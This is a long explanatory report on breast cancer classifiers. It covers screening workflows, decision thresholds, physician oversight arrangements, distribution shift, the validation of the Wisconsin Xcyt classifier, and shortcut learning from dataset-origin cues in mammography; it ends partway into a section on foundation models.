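# Breast cancer classifiers in clinical use: single-institution training data, changing imaging equipment and physician oversight

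## What does a breast cancer classifier do, and where does the physician come in?

A breast cancer classifier is a computer model that scores each case by how likely it is to be cancer. The case may be a mammogram, which is an X-ray of the breast, or a list of measurements from an image, such as the sizes and outlines of cells a doctor has drawn out through a needle. A physician, or a rule that physicians agreed on beforehand, turns the score, which is not itself a diagnosis, into a decision to call the woman back, take a tissue sample or do nothing until her next appointment.

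*Transforming Breast Imaging* (Lastrucci, Iosca and colleagues, 2025) traces breast cancer classifiers to the computer-aided detection systems of the late twentieth century, which marked suspicious areas on a mammogram and often raised too many false alarms. Current systems learn to recognise patterns associated with cancer by training on large collections of labelled mammograms. Many Swedish regions have begun to use them in routine screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

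### From mammogram to diagnosis

Most of the women in the studies behind this report had no symptoms when they had their mammogram. Screening programmes invite women by age. The UK invites them every three years from 50 up to their 71st birthday, and Sweden invites them from 40 to 74. A radiographer takes two views of each breast. Two readers then assess the images, and a third reader or a consensus meeting settles disagreements. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on screening and symptomatic breast imaging* (2025) makes this process, called double reading, mandatory for UK screening, and most organised European programmes also use it.

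If the readers see something suspicious, they recall the woman to an assessment clinic. There she has what the NHS's *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment*, updated in January 2026, calls triple assessment: more imaging (usually mammograms and ultrasound), a clinical examination and, if doubt remains, a needle biopsy. The diagnosis is normally based on a pathologist's examination of the tissue under a microscope.

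In Wales, the number of women falls steeply along this path. Breast Test Wales screened 133,339 women in the year to March 2024 and recalled 4,816 of them (3.6%), according to Public Health Wales' *Breast Test Wales Annual Statistical Report 2023-24* (2026). Of those recalled, 2,351 had a needle biopsy. The programme found 1,303 cancers, or 9.8 per 1,000 women screened, so nearly three in four recalled women did not have cancer. England's detection rate was similar, at 9.0 per 1,000 among 2.15 million women in 2024/25, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026).

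Women who have found a lump go to the same clinic. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends ultrasound as the first test for those under 40 and mammography for older women, followed by a biopsy for most solid lumps.

Classifiers enter this pathway at two points. Most current products analyse the mammogram, before anyone has decided on a recall, while an older family analyses the needle sample. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin built the best-known of the older classifiers in the 1990s. It used loose cells drawn out of a lump by fine-needle aspiration. A program measured the cells' nuclei on a digitised microscope image, and the classifier worked only from those measurements. Clinical practice has since moved away from such samples. NHS guidance now prefers core biopsy, which removes a small cylinder of tissue, and accepts loose cells as the sole basis for a diagnosis only where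 a core biopsy is impossible.

The two families can go wrong in different ways. A model that uses measured features depends on whoever or whatever measures them, and it can't use anything that nobody chose to measure. A model that reads whole images can pick up signs of cancer that nobody thought to define, but it can also pick up traces of the machine that took the picture.

One example of a whole-image system is Transpara, a commercial product that appears in many of the studies below. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes how version 1.5 scores an examination. The software first adjusts image brightness to remove differences between manufacturers. Two neural networks then search the images, one for calcifications (specks of calcium, which can accompany early cancer) and one for soft-tissue lesions. The software combines their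 findings and gives each suspicious region a score from 1 to 100. By default, it marks regions that score above 60. It also scores the whole examination from 1 to 10, based on the most suspicious finding.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

To act on a score, someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score at or above which a case counts as suspicious. This choice affects the model's sensitivity, the share of cancers it flags, and its specificity, the share of cancer-free cases it leaves unflagged. Low sensitivity means missed cancers, and low specificity means false alarms.

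Suppose that 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have cancer. This proportion is realistic. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) gives about 50 cancers per 10,000 screens for European programmes that invite women every two years. In *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, the studies that counted only cancers found at screening had 64 to 71 per 10,000.

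Two Norwegian studies supply plausible thresholds. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* covers 99,489 examinations. The top score of 10 went to 10.5% of them and to 79.7% of the cancers, which gives a specificity of about 90%. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* uses a much stricter threshold, set to match the first human reader's specificity of 97.6%, and reports a sensitivity of 68.3%. The table treats both thresholds as settings of one model, applies them to the 10,000 women, and assumes that every flagged woman is recalled.

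| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 68.3% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97.6% |
| Cancers flagged, of 60 | 48 | 41 |
| Cancers missed | 12 | 19 |
| False alarms, of 9,940 cancer-free women | 994 | 239 |
| Recall rate | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| AUC (assumed) | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Raising the threshold, without changing the model itself, spares 755 healthy women a recall but misses seven more cancers. Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is a poor measure here because a model that flagged nobody would be right about 9,940 of 10,000 women.

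The AUC, in the last row of the table, stays the same because it measures only how well the model ranks cases and does not depend on the threshold. Pairing each of the 60 women who have cancer with each of the 9,940 who do not gives 596,400 pairs. The AUC is the fraction of these pairs in which the woman with cancer has the higher score, counting each tie as half a pair. If there are 536,760 such pairs, the AUC is 0.90. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but a hospital cannot use it to work out how many women it will recall. If a new machine raised every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, while a fixed threshold would flag more women.

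Small changes to the threshold can have large effects. Sossavi and colleagues list two Transpara thresholds for a study of the whole screening population of Southern Denmark, about 9.57 and 9.71 on a ten-point scale. According to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the lower threshold would have produced 3,369 more recalls than the first human reader, an increase of 48%. The higher threshold kept recalls level with the reader's, but sensitivity was 5.1 percentage points lower.

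Sensitivity also depends on which cancers a study counts, so figures from studies with different follow-up are not comparable. Interval cancers, which are found between a negative screen and the next scheduled one, are typically more aggressive than screen-detected cancers. In the larger Norwegian study, 89.7% of screen-detected cancers had a score of 10, against 44.6% of interval cancers. A study with no follow-up counts only screen-detected cancers and will report a higher sensitivity. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, followed women for 39 months and also counted cancers found at the next screening round. Measured this way, standard double reading by two humans had a sensitivity of only 48.0%.

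### Which errors the physician can still catch

The screening pathway provides a further check on false alarms but not on missed cancers. A woman with a false alarm goes to an assessment clinic, where physicians can correct the error using ultrasound, physical examination and biopsy. The error causes her anxiety and perhaps an unnecessary biopsy, but nobody treats her for cancer based on a score alone. A woman whose cancer is missed receives a normal result, and no one looks again until she has symptoms or is next invited for screening. Whether a physician can catch a missed cancer therefore depends on whether they look at the mammogram and what they know when they do.

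In one arrangement, the physician sees the software's marks or heatmap over the image while reading it, and then makes the decision. In both studies of this arrangement in the review by Sossavi and colleagues, the decision was entirely the radiologist's, and no threshold applied. She can in principle correct any of the model's errors, whether by dismissing a mark on a harmless cyst or by recalling a woman whom the model scored low. But she no longer forms her opinion independently, which leaves room for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it to be wrong.

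**Readers can see the model's output after committing to a first opinion.** A falsely low score then cannot stop them from recalling a woman. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on such a scheme in Aberdeen, the GEMINI study. Among 10,889 women, the model flagged 1,345 whom double reading had not recalled. Physicians reviewed those mammograms again, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers.

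Their reasons for dismissing the other 1,290 flags show what a physician can add. In 53.6% of these cases, comparison with earlier mammograms showed no notable change, and in 30.2% the marked region looked benign. Most reviews took less than half a minute. Some dismissals may prove to be mistakes, but the three-year follow-up that would reveal them is not yet complete. A cancer that both the readers and the model missed would still go undetected.

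In **triage**, the physician reads only the cases that the model passes on, which saves the most work. In the simplest form, the software files low-scoring mammograms as normal and no human sees them. This happened to 20% to 70% of examinations in the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed. The physician can still catch false alarms among the cases she receives, but she cannot catch a cancer that the software has filed as normal.

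How many cancers would be missed depends on the cut-off. In the larger Norwegian study, about a fifth of examinations had the lowest score, 1. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, 26 of the 1,254 cancers in the sample had that score. Human readers had found three of the 26 at screening; the other 23 were interval cancers, which the readers had not caught either. A cautious cut-off would therefore seem to miss few cancers that are found in normal practice, though a higher one would miss more.

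Some schemes also let the model recall the highest-scoring women by itself, so a physician first sees any false positives among them at the assessment clinic. Others use the score only to decide how many people read each mammogram, which was one or two in Lund University's MASAI trial.

**Arbitrating between reader and model.** The model replaces the second reader, and when its result differs from the first reader's, one or two other physicians decide. They can catch an error that only the reader or only the model made. They never see a cancer that both missed, and if both raise a false alarm, a centre that arbitrates only disagreements recalls the patient without further review.

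Warren and colleagues tested this arrangement on past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, with 22 readers arbitrating. The readers removed most of the model's false alarms. They also overruled the model in 93 cases in which the woman had cancer or developed it later: 13 screen-detected cancers, 28 interval cancers and 52 that were found at the next round. Experts had recorded the true position of the cancer for 84 of these women, and in 36 of them the model had marked the wrong place. A physician who dismisses such a mark because the tissue under it is healthy has judged the mark correctly, even though the woman has cancer.

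### Three ways for the data to change

A classifier's threshold and every published figure for its sensitivity and specificity come from images of particular women taken on particular machines. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it is used on. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, name three forms of it: acquisition shift, where the images change; population shift, where the patients change; and prevalence shift, where the share of patients who have cancer changes.

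The same breast can look different on another manufacturer's mammography machine, or on the same machine after a software upgrade. The team in Aberdeen paused all hardware and software changes to the machines during their study because earlier work had indicated that such changes might affect the model's performance. An ordinary hospital cannot pause such changes for long. When the resulting shifts in the images build up over time, they are called imaging drift.

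The two London centres are only a few miles apart, yet 18.6% of the women at one were Asian, against 8.8% at the other. A model tuned at the second would therefore be used on a different mix of women at the first. That may not affect its performance, and before arbitration the model's sensitivity and specificity were similar at both. The centres also used different equipment. Practically every mammogram at the first came from a Hologic machine, while about a tenth of those at the second came from a Siemens machine. Changes in patients and equipment tend to occur together like this, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a drop in performance.

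The chance that a flagged woman has cancer depends on how common cancer is among the women screened. In Wales, screening found cancer in 7.6 of every 1,000 women who came on their first invitation, and in 18.6 of every 1,000 who referred themselves or came through their GP. If we apply the stricter threshold from the table and assume that cancers and healthy breasts look the same in both groups, sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Among 10,000 first-time attenders, the model would then flag 52 women with cancer and 238 without, so a flagged woman would have an 18% chance of having cancer. Among 10,000 referred women, it would flag 127 with cancer and 236 without, and the chance would be 35%. These percentages are rough because the Welsh rates leave out interval cancers, but the chance would certainly be higher in the referred group. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence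 Shifts* (2023) warns that a threshold that balances misses and false alarms well in one group may balance them poorly in another.

These shifts can look alike. If a hospital's model starts to flag more women, cancer may have become more common among the women screened, or a new machine may be producing images that the model scores higher. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that the remedies differ. A light adjustment of the model's outputs can often correct for a change in prevalence, while changed images require corrections to the images or further training of the model. If a hospital mistakes changed images for a change in prevalence and adjusts the outputs, it may make the scores considerably worse.

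## What does high accuracy on one hospital's data show?

Researchers have trained classifiers on the Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer dataset for more than thirty years, and current ones separate its malignant cases from its benign ones almost perfectly. The dataset holds 569 needle aspirates from one hospital, 212 malignant and 357 benign, with 30 measurements of cell nuclei for each. Because the data are public and the original classifier, Xcyt, was simple, we can determine fairly precisely what to conclude from its accuracy figures and where they stop applying.

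### How Xcyt reached a diagnosis

The University of Wisconsin Hospitals began collecting samples from consecutive patients with palpable lumps in 1984, according to Street's *Xcyt*. *Computerized Diagnosis of Breast Fine-Needle Aspirates* (Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian, 1997) describes the procedure. After the aspiration, the physician spread the cells by pulling two glass slides apart horizontally, fixed them in alcohol and stained them with haematoxylin and eosin, two standard dyes. An operator picked an area where few nuclei overlapped, and a video camera on the microscope captured it as a grey-scale image of 640 by 400 pixels.

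The operator then used a mouse to trace rough outlines around 10 to 20 nuclei. The software fitted each outline to the true edge of the nucleus using a "snake", a closed curve that moves towards sharp changes in brightness while staying fairly smooth. This took two to five minutes per slide, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's page on the project.

For each nucleus, the program computed ten features, which describe size (such as radius and area), shape (such as smoothness and symmetry) and texture. It summarised each feature over the whole sample by its mean, its standard error and a "worst" value, which is the mean of the three largest values. That gives the 30 measurements in the dataset.

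The classifier used only three of them: worst area, worst smoothness (how much the radius changes from one point on the outline to the next) and mean texture (how much the grey level varies inside the nucleus). It multiplied each by a weight and added them up:

score = w₁ × area + w₂ × smoothness + w₃ × texture

The classifier labelled a sample malignant if its score exceeded a cut-off θ. The cut-off corresponds to a plane in three-dimensional space that divides samples classified as malignant from those classified as benign. The developers looked for weights that would give every malignant sample a score of at least θ + 1 and every benign one a score of at most θ − 1. No plane in these three features met these conditions for all 569 samples, so they used linear programming to find the one with the smallest average shortfall.

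Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian (1995), in *Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer (WDBC)*, point out that a plane in all 30 features separates the two groups without error. They did not use it because simpler classifiers often do better on new cases. Instead, they searched through combinations of one to four features and one to three planes. There are 31,930 ways to choose one to four features from 30.

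Xcyt also estimated the probability that a new sample was malignant. It compared the sample's distance from the plane with those of earlier malignant and benign samples, then applied Bayes' rule. The patient saw her result alongside the curves for the two groups, so that she could judge how firm the diagnosis was. The team labelled any probability between 0.3 and 0.7 "suspicious".

### A run of 176 correct diagnoses

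The team then tested Xcyt on new patients at the same hospital. *Machine learning techniques to diagnose breast cancer from image-processed nuclear features* (Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian, 1994) reported that it had diagnosed the first 54 correctly. By November 1995 it had correctly diagnosed 176 consecutive patients, 119 with benign lumps and 57 with cancer. Only eight of these results were "suspicious".

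Xcyt's perfect record on 57 cancers is compatible, at the usual one-sided 95% confidence level, with a true miss rate of up to about 5%. If Xcyt misses a fraction p of all cancers, its chance of getting all 57 right is (1 − p)⁵⁷, which falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/57), or about 0.051. A classifier that missed 3% of cancers would get all 57 right about 18% of the time. The calculation assumes that future patients are drawn from the same group of women, so the 5% limit holds only for Wisconsin.

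By 1997 the series had grown to 192 patients, and Wolberg and colleagues reported four errors, an accuracy of 97.9%. Three were false alarms. The fourth was a lobular neoplasia, an abnormal growth in the milk-producing lobules, which the team counted as malignant but Xcyt had placed well within the benign range. One miss among 63 cancers raises the upper limit for the miss rate to about 7%.

Taken literally, these reports put all four errors among the last 16 patients, which would be a remarkable cluster. It seems more likely that the team rescored some samples or changed how it counted them. The counts of "suspicious" results are also inconsistent. *Computer-derived nuclear features distinguish malignant from benign breast cytology* (Wolberg, Street and colleagues, 1995) reports nine among the first 128 patients, but the later total for all 176 is eight. The documentation for the public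 data dates from November 1995, so it gives only the run without errors.

The benign diagnoses are also somewhat uncertain. Of the 129 benign lumps in the final series, biopsy confirmed 33. The team accepted the other 96 as benign because they had not changed in size or character for a year. If one of them was a slow-growing cancer, calling it benign would have counted as a correct diagnosis.

### Why cross-validation stays inside the hospital

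Before any new patients arrived, the developers used cross-validation to predict an accuracy of 97.5%. Cross-validation involves splitting the data into parts, training the model on all but one, testing it on the part left out, and repeating until every part has served as the test. The prediction held up well on the 192 new patients. Its weakness was that the team used cross-validation both to choose among thousands of candidate classifiers and to estimate the accuracy of the one chosen, and the highest score among so many candidates is usually partly due to luck.

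Li, Zhang and colleagues avoided this with nested cross-validation in *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026). They divided the 569 samples into five parts and tested the model on each part in turn. Before each test, they used only the other four parts to scale the measurements, tune the model and pick a decision threshold. They compared settings with a second round of cross-validation within those four parts.

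The best of the seven models, a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries, had an AUC of 0.995. A linear version, which draws a flat boundary as Xcyt did, had an AUC of 0.994. At a threshold that balanced the two kinds of error, the linear model flagged 204 of the 212 malignant samples and wrongly flagged three of the 357 benign ones, for a sensitivity of 0.962 and a specificity of 0.992.

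Testing on held-out samples is a sound way to check whether the model has merely memorised its training cases. It cannot show how the model would perform at another hospital, because the held-out samples went through the same hospital's procedure as the training samples. Suppose Wisconsin's microscope had made every nucleus look slightly too large. The error would have affected training and test samples alike, so the model would have fitted its boundary to the enlarged nuclei and its measured accuracy would not have suffered. Li and colleagues describe their validation as internal for this reason. They list specimen preparation, staining, scanning, the software that outlines the nuclei and the pathologist's choice of cells as sources of variation that the dataset does not cover. To find out whether a model depends on these factors, researchers need external validation, a test of the finished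 model on data from an institution that supplied none of its training data.

The dataset is also easy to classify. Even the weakest of the seven models had an AUC of 0.987. In *A Robustness-Oriented Quantum–Classical Hybrid Machine Learning Pipeline for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, Zorlu and Colak (2026) refitted a support vector machine on random subsets of about 20 samples and still got an AUC of at least 0.99. A near-perfect score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a new algorithm is better than an old one.

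### Two errors that internal tests cannot reveal

Xcyt measured area by counting pixels, so its score depends on magnification. If another hospital's microscope and camera enlarge the image by 5% more than Wisconsin's did, every length grows by 5% and every area by about 10% (1.05² = 1.1025). The same nuclei then appear larger, which pushes the score towards malignancy. Some features, such as compactness (the squared perimeter divided by the area), would not change, but the separating plane relies on area.

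A 5% enlargement would probably leave most diagnoses unchanged. Li and colleagues report an average worst radius of 13.4 in benign samples and 21.1 in malignant ones. The enlargement would raise the benign average by 0.67, about 9% of the gap. The samples at risk are those already near the plane, such as the nine benign ones in the 1997 series with probabilities between 0.3 and 0.5. An error that made nuclei appear smaller would be more dangerous, because it would move small-celled cancers towards the benign side. In either case, Xcyt would print a probability as usual, without warning of the error.

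The operator can cause a similar shift by outlining more nuclei, even if the microscope is unchanged. The "worst" area is the mean of the three largest nuclei, so it generally rises with the number outlined. If nuclear areas in a sample follow a bell curve, outlining 30 nuclei instead of 10 raises the expected value by about 0.6 standard deviations. Texture measurements can also shift, because a darker stain or a camera with stronger contrast changes the grey levels.

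**Prevalence.** In the Wisconsin data 37% of the samples were malignant, which reflects who had a needle test at that hospital. A clinic that tests every lump its patients notice might find cancer in far fewer, say 10%. As the Welsh screening figures showed, a flagged case is less likely to be cancer where cancer is rarer. The formula for this chance, called the positive predictive value, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

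Of 1,000 samples at the second clinic, 100 would be malignant. The linear model would flag 96 of these and about 7 of the 900 benign samples, so its positive predictive value would be 96 out of 103, or 93%, compared with 99% in Wisconsin.

The drop is modest because the specificity is so high. The effect is much larger at a lower threshold, which Li and colleagues chose to catch at least 99% of the cancers in the training data.

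| Linear model on the Wisconsin data | Balanced threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 96.2% | 99.1% |
| Specificity | 99.2% | 86.6% |
| Positive predictive value at 37% prevalence | 99% | 81% |
| Positive predictive value at 10% prevalence | 93% | 45% |

At the lower threshold, a flagged sample in the second clinic is more likely to be benign than malignant. A hospital that wants to miss few cancers would favor this threshold.

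Xcyt's probabilities have the same problem. Bayes' rule requires a starting proportion of cancers. If that proportion was the 37% in the training data, a patient given a 70% probability of cancer, the top of the "suspicious" band, would have a true chance of about 30%, the bottom of the band, in a clinic where one lump in ten is malignant.

### What the data leave out

A hospital cannot tell from the Wisconsin dataset whether its own patients resemble those in Wisconsin. The variables listed in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995) are an identification number, the diagnosis and the 30 features. Nayak and Panicker (2026), in *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models for breast cancer*, note that the dataset gives neither age nor ethnicity. Li and colleagues add that it lacks imaging results, tumour size, cancer type,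 receptor status (whether the tumour responds to particular hormones or drugs), treatment and follow-up.

So nobody can use these data to check whether a model misses more cancers in younger women, or more of one type of cancer than another. The data also don't include a date or operator's name for each sample, so nobody can check whether accuracy changed over the years of collection or varied with who drew the outlines.

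### An "external" cohort from the same hospital

Zorlu and Colak developed their models on the 569 samples. To go beyond internal validation, they also used an older Wisconsin dataset, which they call an independent cohort for external validation. Their best model reached an AUC of 0.986 on the 683 patients left in that dataset after exclusions.

The older dataset also came from Dr William H. Wolberg at the University of Wisconsin Hospitals, according to the description that Georgia Tech hosts with a copy of the data. Each sample has nine scores from 1 to 10 for characteristics that Wolberg had chosen for assessment by eye, such as clump thickness, whereas the newer dataset has computed features.

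Since the two datasets share no features, a model trained on one can't run on the other. Zorlu and Colak therefore selected features and trained new models on 70% of the older dataset, then tested them on the remaining 210 patients. They disclose this in the body of the paper, where they call it "method-level external validation". It could be described more plainly as two internal validations of the same method. The result suggests that the method works with both hand-scored and computed features, but they did not test any model on another hospital's samples.

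In another experiment, which comes closer to a real shift, Zorlu and Colak sorted the 569 samples into four groups by mean nuclear radius, trained on three groups and tested on the fourth. The AUC fell from 0.998 on an ordinary held-out sample to an average of 0.964 for the support vector machine, and from 0.992 to 0.938 for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Some of this drop may come from the grouping rather than from unfamiliar data, because nuclear size is one of the main signs of cancer and can be less useful for ranking samples whose nuclei are similar in size.

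### The test at Vanderbilt

Xcyt had one external test. In *Indeterminate Fine-Needle Aspiration of the Breast*, Teague, Wolberg and colleagues applied it to 56 aspirates from Vanderbilt University Hospital in Tennessee that pathologists there had been unable to call benign or malignant under the microscope. Surgical biopsy later showed that 19 were malignant and 37 benign. Xcyt classified 42 of the 56 correctly (75%). It correctly identified 14 of the 19 cancers (a sensitivity of 73.7%) and 28 of the 37 benign lumps (a specificity of 75.7%).

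These figures aren't directly comparable with the 97.9% from Wisconsin. Such "indeterminate" samples made up only about 7% of Vanderbilt's breast aspirates and were the hardest to diagnose, while the Wisconsin series included all the easy ones. The sensitivity estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 91%, because it is based on only 19 cancers.

In other respects the test favored Xcyt. Teague and colleagues chose the threshold, a probability of 0.3, because it gave the best combined sensitivity and specificity on the same 56 samples used for the test. Their individual results show that at 0.5, which corresponds to the separating plane, Xcyt would have found 12 of the 19 cancers instead of 14, with four false alarms instead of nine. The paper also understates the false-negative rate as 13.5%, because it divides the five missed cancers by the 37 benign cases.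 Dividing by the 19 cancers gives 26%.

Xcyt gave all five missed cancers a probability of malignancy below 10%, so none fell into the "suspicious" band that was meant to warn the physician. All five slides had also been made with a smearing technique that was absent from the training data. Vanderbilt's staff sometimes pulled the two slides apart vertically, which can leave the cells in thick layers, while the Wisconsin slides had all been pulled apart horizontally. The vertical smears are a plausible but unproven cause of the errors. Teague and colleagues do not report how many of the correctly classified slides had vertical smears, and three of the missed tumours were low-grade cancers, whose small, regular nuclei look nearly benign anyway.

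The operators also chose cells differently. The Wisconsin operator looked for an area where few nuclei overlapped, while the Vanderbilt operator chose the most abnormal-looking nuclei on the slide, which could have added false alarms. Both studies used the same camera model, so the test does not show how different equipment would affect the results.

A 1995 abstract by Wolberg and colleagues probably describes nearly the same samples as the Vanderbilt list, so it is unlikely to be a second external test. The abstract covers 57 aspirates that others had diagnosed elsewhere as "suspicious". Xcyt put 11 of them in its own suspicious band and classified 39 of the other 46 correctly. The Vanderbilt list also has 11 samples in that band and 39 correct results among the rest.

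No published study seems to have tested Xcyt on an ordinary consecutive series from another hospital. In 1997 its developers wrote that they had validated it for "one investigator located at a single institution", and that a system for use at several sites should be trained on samples that several investigators took and analysed at different institutions. Street's account of the project nevertheless describes plans to offer Xcyt over the internet to even the most isolated medical facilities, where the smears, stains and cameras could all have differed.

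## Why do image classifiers lose accuracy at other hospitals?

Unlike Xcyt, a neural network that reads whole mammograms can pick up traces of the hospital that produced them. If most of the cancers in its training data came from one hospital and most of the normal cases from another, the network can lower its training error by recognising the hospital. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The shortcut fails at a third hospital, but an ordinary held-out test does not reveal this because its images come from the same two hospitals, where the shortcut still works.

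### A shortcut in numbers

Suppose a developer collects 2,000 mammograms, half of them with cancer. Hospital A, a referral centre, supplies 900 cancers and 100 normal cases. Hospital B, which runs a screening programme, supplies 100 cancers and 900 normal cases. Their machines produce images of slightly different sharpness. There is also one real sign of cancer, which appears in 70% of cancers and 20% of normal cases at both hospitals.

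| | Cancers | Normal cases | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, sign present | 630 | 20 | 97% |
| Hospital A, sign absent | 270 | 80 | 77% |
| Hospital B, sign present | 70 | 180 | 28% |
| Hospital B, sign absent | 30 | 720 | 4% |

Training moves the network's score for each kind of image towards the share in the last column. At a 50% decision threshold, the network then flags every image from A and none from B, and gets 90% of cases right. A network that used only the real sign would get 75% right, so training favours the shortcut.

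On held-out images from A and B, the network has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and an AUC of 0.945. At a third hospital whose images look like B's, no woman can score above 28%, so the network misses every cancer. If the third hospital's images look like A's, the network flags every woman. The AUC is 0.75 in both cases because the real sign still ranks some women correctly. Someone who looked only at the AUC would see a moderate decline, even though the classifier is useless at its threshold.

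*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar situation in chest X-rays. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Predicting the label from the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

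Much of that drop occurred because the combined AUC overstated the network's accuracy. The network's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The combined figure was higher than both because it also counts pairs with one patient from each hospital, and the network could rank many of those correctly by recognising the hospital. This would not have been difficult, since another network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two.

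A network trained at a single hospital can still learn shortcuts. Zech and colleagues found that networks could also recognise the department where an X-ray was taken, and departments can differ greatly in how many of their patients are ill. When networks trained at one of the two hospitals were tested at the other, the AUC fell from 0.802 to 0.717 for one hospital's networks and from 0.750 to 0.695 for the other's.

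### Traces of the source in mammograms

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists cues that networks have exploited in medical images, including the make of an MRI scanner, a surgeon's pen marks on skin and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray. Networks can also use cues that people cannot see, so a physician who inspects the images may find nothing wrong.

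In some public mammography datasets, the cue is so strong that a classifier doesn't need to analyze the image itself. In *Label leakage through file headers*, a preprint from the company Qanary, Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) gave a simple classifier only each image's width, height, total pixel count and proportions. On the Saudi dataset KAU-BCMD, it separated suspicious mammograms from negative ones with an AUC of 0.979 in the public version and 1.000 in a local copy. No suspicious image had the same dimensions as any negative one, perhaps because the two groups had gone through different export procedures.

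Developers normally resize all images before training, which hides the original dimensions from the network. But shrinking a large image and a small one to the same size can leave them with different amounts of fine detail. After Toufah and colleagues resized everything to 224 by 224 pixels, four basic measures of sharpness and contrast still gave an AUC of 0.847. A network could therefore do well on this dataset without learning anything about cancer.

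The Chinese dataset CMMD has a different flaw. It has two parts, one with 50.9% malignant cases and the other with 98.4%, so knowing which part a case belongs to predicts malignancy with an AUC of 0.775. CBIS-DDSM, an American collection of scanned film, has a weaker cue: image dimensions gave an average AUC of 0.654. Whether that exceeded the team's limit of 0.60 depended partly on which statistic the team chose after seeing the results. Two other datasets passed the image-dimensions test, the only test the team ran on them.

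### Adding outside cancers to a screening programme's data

Because cancers are scarce in screening data, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, added cases from two outside datasets, CMMD and CBIS-DDSM, to data from the screening programme of Newfoundland and Labrador in Canada. The programme's dataset has 5,997 examinations, of which 149 were suspicious enough for a recall. Neither outside dataset has any normal screening examinations, so they supplied only positive cases, and every normal case came from Newfoundland and Labrador.

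The team cropped every image to the breast, blacked out the background and stretched the brightness to a common range. Mammo-CLIP, a network already trained on mammograms, then turned each image into a list of numbers. The team left this network unchanged ("frozen") and trained only a simple classifier on the numbers.

The team trained a classifier to find suspicious examinations, first on Newfoundland cases alone and then with outside cases added, and tested each version on the same held-out Newfoundland images. Every version used the threshold the team had chosen for the Newfoundland-only version.

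| Training data | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland only | 0.737 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| With positives from CMMD | 0.644 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| With positives from CBIS-DDSM | 0.640 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| With positives from both | 0.620 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Adding positive cases made the classifier miss a larger share of them. The size of the effect is uncertain because only a fifth of the 149 suspicious examinations, about 30, were used for testing. The labels record suspicion at screening, so the lower sensitivity means that the classifier missed more suspicious examinations, not all of which would have been cancers.

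To look for the cause, the team then used the same set-up to train the classifier to identify which of the three datasets an image came from. It was right for at least 98.8% of the images from each dataset, with an average AUC of 0.9998, so preparing the images in the same way had not removed all the differences between the datasets.

Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues attribute the decline to differences between the datasets, which led the classifier to recognise the source of an image. The training data encouraged this because every outside image in it was positive. But source recognition alone does not explain two results. If the classifier had learned to treat the look of a Newfoundland image as a sign of health, it should have given all Newfoundland images lower scores. Specificity should then have risen as sensitivity fell, but it did not. The team also ran tests in which some of the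 positive cases came from the outside datasets. A classifier that relied on the source should have identified those cases almost perfectly, yet the AUC was only about 0.65. Unless outside cases made up a small part of those tests, something else also contributed to the decline.

The way the team trained the classifier may explain why adding outside cases made it worse. Each batch of 80 images had a fixed quota of 20 positives, so outside cases must have displaced many local ones. Obvious cancers from diagnostic clinics may have replaced the subtle findings that matter in screening. The experiment shows that an image's source is easy to identify from the image itself, but it does not establish that this caused the harm from the outside cases.

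### How much accuracy do models lose on outside datasets?

Germani, Selin-Türk and colleagues (2025) assembled ten mammography datasets, nine public and one from a hospital in Lebanon, for *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography*. They used five foundation models, which are large pretrained networks that developers reuse for new tasks. They left each network unchanged and trained a separate classifier on each dataset to sort images into healthy, benign and malignant. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1.

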